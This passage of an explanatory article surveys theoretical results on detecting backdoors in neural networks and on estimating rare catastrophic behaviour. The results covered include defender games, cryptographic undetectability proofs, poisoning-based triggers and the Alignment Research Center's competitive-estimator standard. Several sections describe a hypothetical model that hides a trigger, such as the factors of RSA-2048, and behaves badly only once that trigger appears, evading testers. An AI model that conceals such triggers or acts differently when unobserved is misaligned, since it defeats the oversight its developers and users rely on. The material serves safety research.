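The defender wins by predicting what an unmodified function would output on the suspicious input. The defender runs the function on a random batch of inputs, small enough that it will probably miss the ones the attacker changed, and learns from the results. The defender repeats this with fresh batches, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises an alarm if the vote disagrees with the function's actual output.

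In a constructed example with a VC dimension of one million and ε = 10⁻⁹, each batch contains about 200 million inputs, and the bound in the proof guarantees that the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time. If the VC dimension is instead a trillion and ε is unchanged, VC × ε is 1,000, and the defender can do no better than guess against the worst attacker. The VC dimension of a neural network architecture generally grows at least as fast as its number of weights. For a network with a trillion weights, the theorem therefore guarantees reliable defence only against backdoors that alter far less than one input in a trillion.

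This defender benefits when a function differs from a normal one on very few inputs, because such a function has to be irregular in a way that relearning it would smooth out. That rarity only makes it harder to estimate a rate by sampling.

#### Efficient defenders

In general, this strategy takes exponential time. It becomes efficient if the class is efficiently PAC learnable, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, learn any function in the class to any chosen accuracy from random labelled examples. Every such class is efficiently defendable, as long as the backdoor alters a small enough fraction of inputs.

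Defence can also take much less computation than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If the inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf that the suspicious input reaches, meaning the number of bits checked along the way. In a constructed example, a tree has 1,000 leaves and the input reaches one at depth 40. A random input reaches any particular leaf at that depth with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, so all leaves at least that deep account for less than one random input in a billion. A backdoor is then a plausible explanation. Estimation is easy for these trees too, because the exact rate is the sum of 2⁻ᵈ over all leaves that output 1, where d is a leaf's depth.

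Looking for unusual internal states doesn't work for every class. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a harmless one on a single input out of 2ⁿ, but every gate in it receives each possible pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so a defender who checked the gates for rare patterns would find none. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form reveals a rare pattern, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence for formulas might start with this kind of rewriting.

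They prove that if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing on polynomial-size circuits, even if the backdoor changes the output on only one of 2ⁿ inputs. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of function used in the proof. But they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers have a hard time reverse engineering trained networks.

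#### Recognising a trigger and estimating its rate

The defender in this game has to recognise a triggering input, while an estimator has to calculate how often an output occurs. Either task can be easy when the other is hard. In the impossibility proof, f and f* both output 1 on about half of all inputs, so an estimate of 0.5 is accurate for both, although no efficient defender can recognise the trigger. In the twenty-detector network, a defender given an input containing the trigger can see that the threshold unit is active, which almost never happens otherwise. Yet the independence-based estimate is too low by a factor of 10³¹.

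The impossibility result therefore doesn't show that estimation is hard. Eric Neyman's example shows this difficulty more directly, because no efficient method can tell its two kinds of function apart, and 1/(2N) is the best available estimate for both.

### Telling a backdoored model from a clean one

Other results concern a defender who must decide whether a model contains a backdoor without having a suspicious input to examine. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for certain training methods, no efficient test can distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, even with access to the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for a restricted class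 of deep networks, backdoored and clean models can be so similar statistically that even a test with unlimited computing power would do barely better than guessing.

Neither result shows that an estimator would give a wrong rate on a stated distribution. In the setting of Bogdanov and colleagues, there is little room for such an error, because backdoored and clean networks that are statistically almost the same also have almost the same true rates on any distribution that testers fix in advance. The backdoor's owner has the advantage of knowing how to choose unusual inputs, in this case very different inputs that the network maps to nearly the same output.

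#### Detection without assumptions about the attacker

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) ask whether a detector could work against every attack. In their setting, an attacker may replace some of a model's training samples with backdoored ones. The detector receives the trained model and some additional clean samples, and must decide whether the attacker did so. A universal detector has to work for every clean distribution and every backdoored distribution that differs from it by at least a set amount.

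If the data can take infinitely many values, any universal detector has a worst-case error rate of one half, the same as guessing, even if it receives the entire training set and knows the exact distribution of clean data. With finitely many possible values, a universal detector can exist, but it may need an enormous training set. For MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, an error rate of 10% would require at least 10⁹⁴² training images, even if the clean and backdoored distributions could overlap by only 0.1%. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements with about two million possible records, the same formula gives a minimum of about 60 training records.

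More computing power would not help, because this limit is statistical. But the theorem shows only that each detector fails on some combination of data and attack. A detector designed for a particular kind of attack can still work. Pichler and colleagues conclude that detectors need to take the attacker into account or make specific assumptions about the data or the attack. They point out that almost all published defences are tested only on backdoored models, so nobody knows how often they would raise false alarms on clean ones.

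*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al., 2023) makes the related argument that, without assumptions about the training data, a detector cannot distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. For example, a planted circuit that detects ten words could have the same wiring as the contract recogniser described earlier.

An estimator can ignore whether a circuit was planted, because two circuits with the same behaviour have the same rare-event rate, whoever built them. The limits on detection do affect arguments that start from the claim that a circuit looks deliberate. For example, an estimator that switched to a reference class of deliberately wired networks would need an assumption about how often natural training produces the same wiring.

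#### Triggers learned from poisoned labels

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, reports a result that favours defenders when a backdoor enters a model only through the labels of doctored training data. Any procedure that successfully installs a trigger rule this way is also an algorithm for learning the rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure to reconstruct the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way.

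Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the reconstruction improved together when the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the rule was based on a cryptographically hard learning problem.

The defender needs labelled examples, which are hard to collect when the trigger is rare. Suppose the attacker used 1,000 examples containing the trigger, and the trigger appears in one prompt in a billion. The defender would need about a trillion prompts to collect as many, and would also have to know which prompts contained the trigger. The theorem does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tailor the training inputs to a secret key. It also does not give a rate, but a tester who had reconstructed the rule could count how often it matched in a large log of prompts.

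### When a correct estimate is still negligible

The model that behaves badly only when shown the factors of RSA-2048 would be a problem even for a perfect estimator. If the testers drew candidate factors at random, the estimator would return about 10⁻³⁰⁸. But suppose somebody is certain to publish the factors ten years after the model's release, and people will then show them to the model. The probability of bad behaviour over the model's lifetime would be close to 1. A better estimator would not reduce this gap, because the estimate is already correct for the testers' distribution.

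Testers can describe a more useful distribution, such as one in which one input in a thousand contains the factors of RSA-2048. The true rate is then about one in a thousand, but nobody can currently generate the inputs containing the factors. An estimator that worked from the description might still get the right answer, because the factors multiply to RSA-2048 by definition and so would pass the model's check. This is close to Jacob Hilton's hope of specifying inputs indirectly.

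It would work only if the testers guessed the right puzzle. They might find the number stored in the weights, unless obfuscation had hidden it. The signal doesn't have to be a puzzle. The Alignment Research Center mentions a system that predicts its opportunity from "arcane sociological principles", which testers might be unable to describe.

### Matching the information available to the model

The Center responds with a weaker standard. It accepts that accurate estimates are probably infeasible in general, and asks only that an estimate be competitive with the AI system or with the process that trained it. *Low Probability Estimation* reports the argument that this standard "might not be that high of a bar".

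The Center explains the idea with a model that acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a formula F. The average probability of catastrophe over random formulas is a reasonable estimate if F is random, but far too low if training selected F because many inputs satisfy it. Then the training process had the information needed for a better estimate and used it efficiently, so an estimator that follows the training might be able to use it too.

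This is a good answer to NP-hardness, because the estimator no longer has to succeed on circuits that neither the model nor its training process could have understood. However, an estimate for a single network can still be wrong by any factor. In a constructed example, one network in a thousand has a rate of 10⁻⁶, the others have a rate of zero, and nothing available to the model or its training process distinguishes them. The standard allows an estimate of 10⁻⁹ for every network, which is a thousand times too low for the one that can fail. That error may be acceptable when looking for deliberate misbehaviour, but less so when trying to prevent accidents.

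The weaker standard deals with obfuscation only if somebody can watch the training. Winer thinks it would be completely infeasible to extract everything a model knows from its finished weights, but that observing training could probably produce an overseer he calls "epistemically competitive". The backdoor-defence game gives some support for this, because in the proof that efficient defence is impossible for circuits, a defender with the secret key behind the function could easily recognise the trigger. Christiano and colleagues therefore want researchers to study versions of the game in which the defender learns how the function was made.

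A record supplied by somebody else is less reassuring, because the result of Goldwasser and colleagues still applies after the trainer reveals the random numbers. No efficient test can tell them from honestly generated ones. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several servers could generate them together, with one honest server being enough. This would help a client who is only buying computing power. They consider it much harder to protect a client who also relies on the provider's expertise.

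For the RSA-2048 trigger, the standard identifies the missing information but not how to obtain it. If the model assigns a 5% probability to somebody factoring the number within ten years, the estimate should reflect that, but somebody would first have to elicit this latent knowledge. The model might also have no such probability to elicit. Waiting for the factors has no downside for the model, so it could follow its plan without ever estimating how likely they are to appear. An estimate that matched the model's information would then still be negligible.
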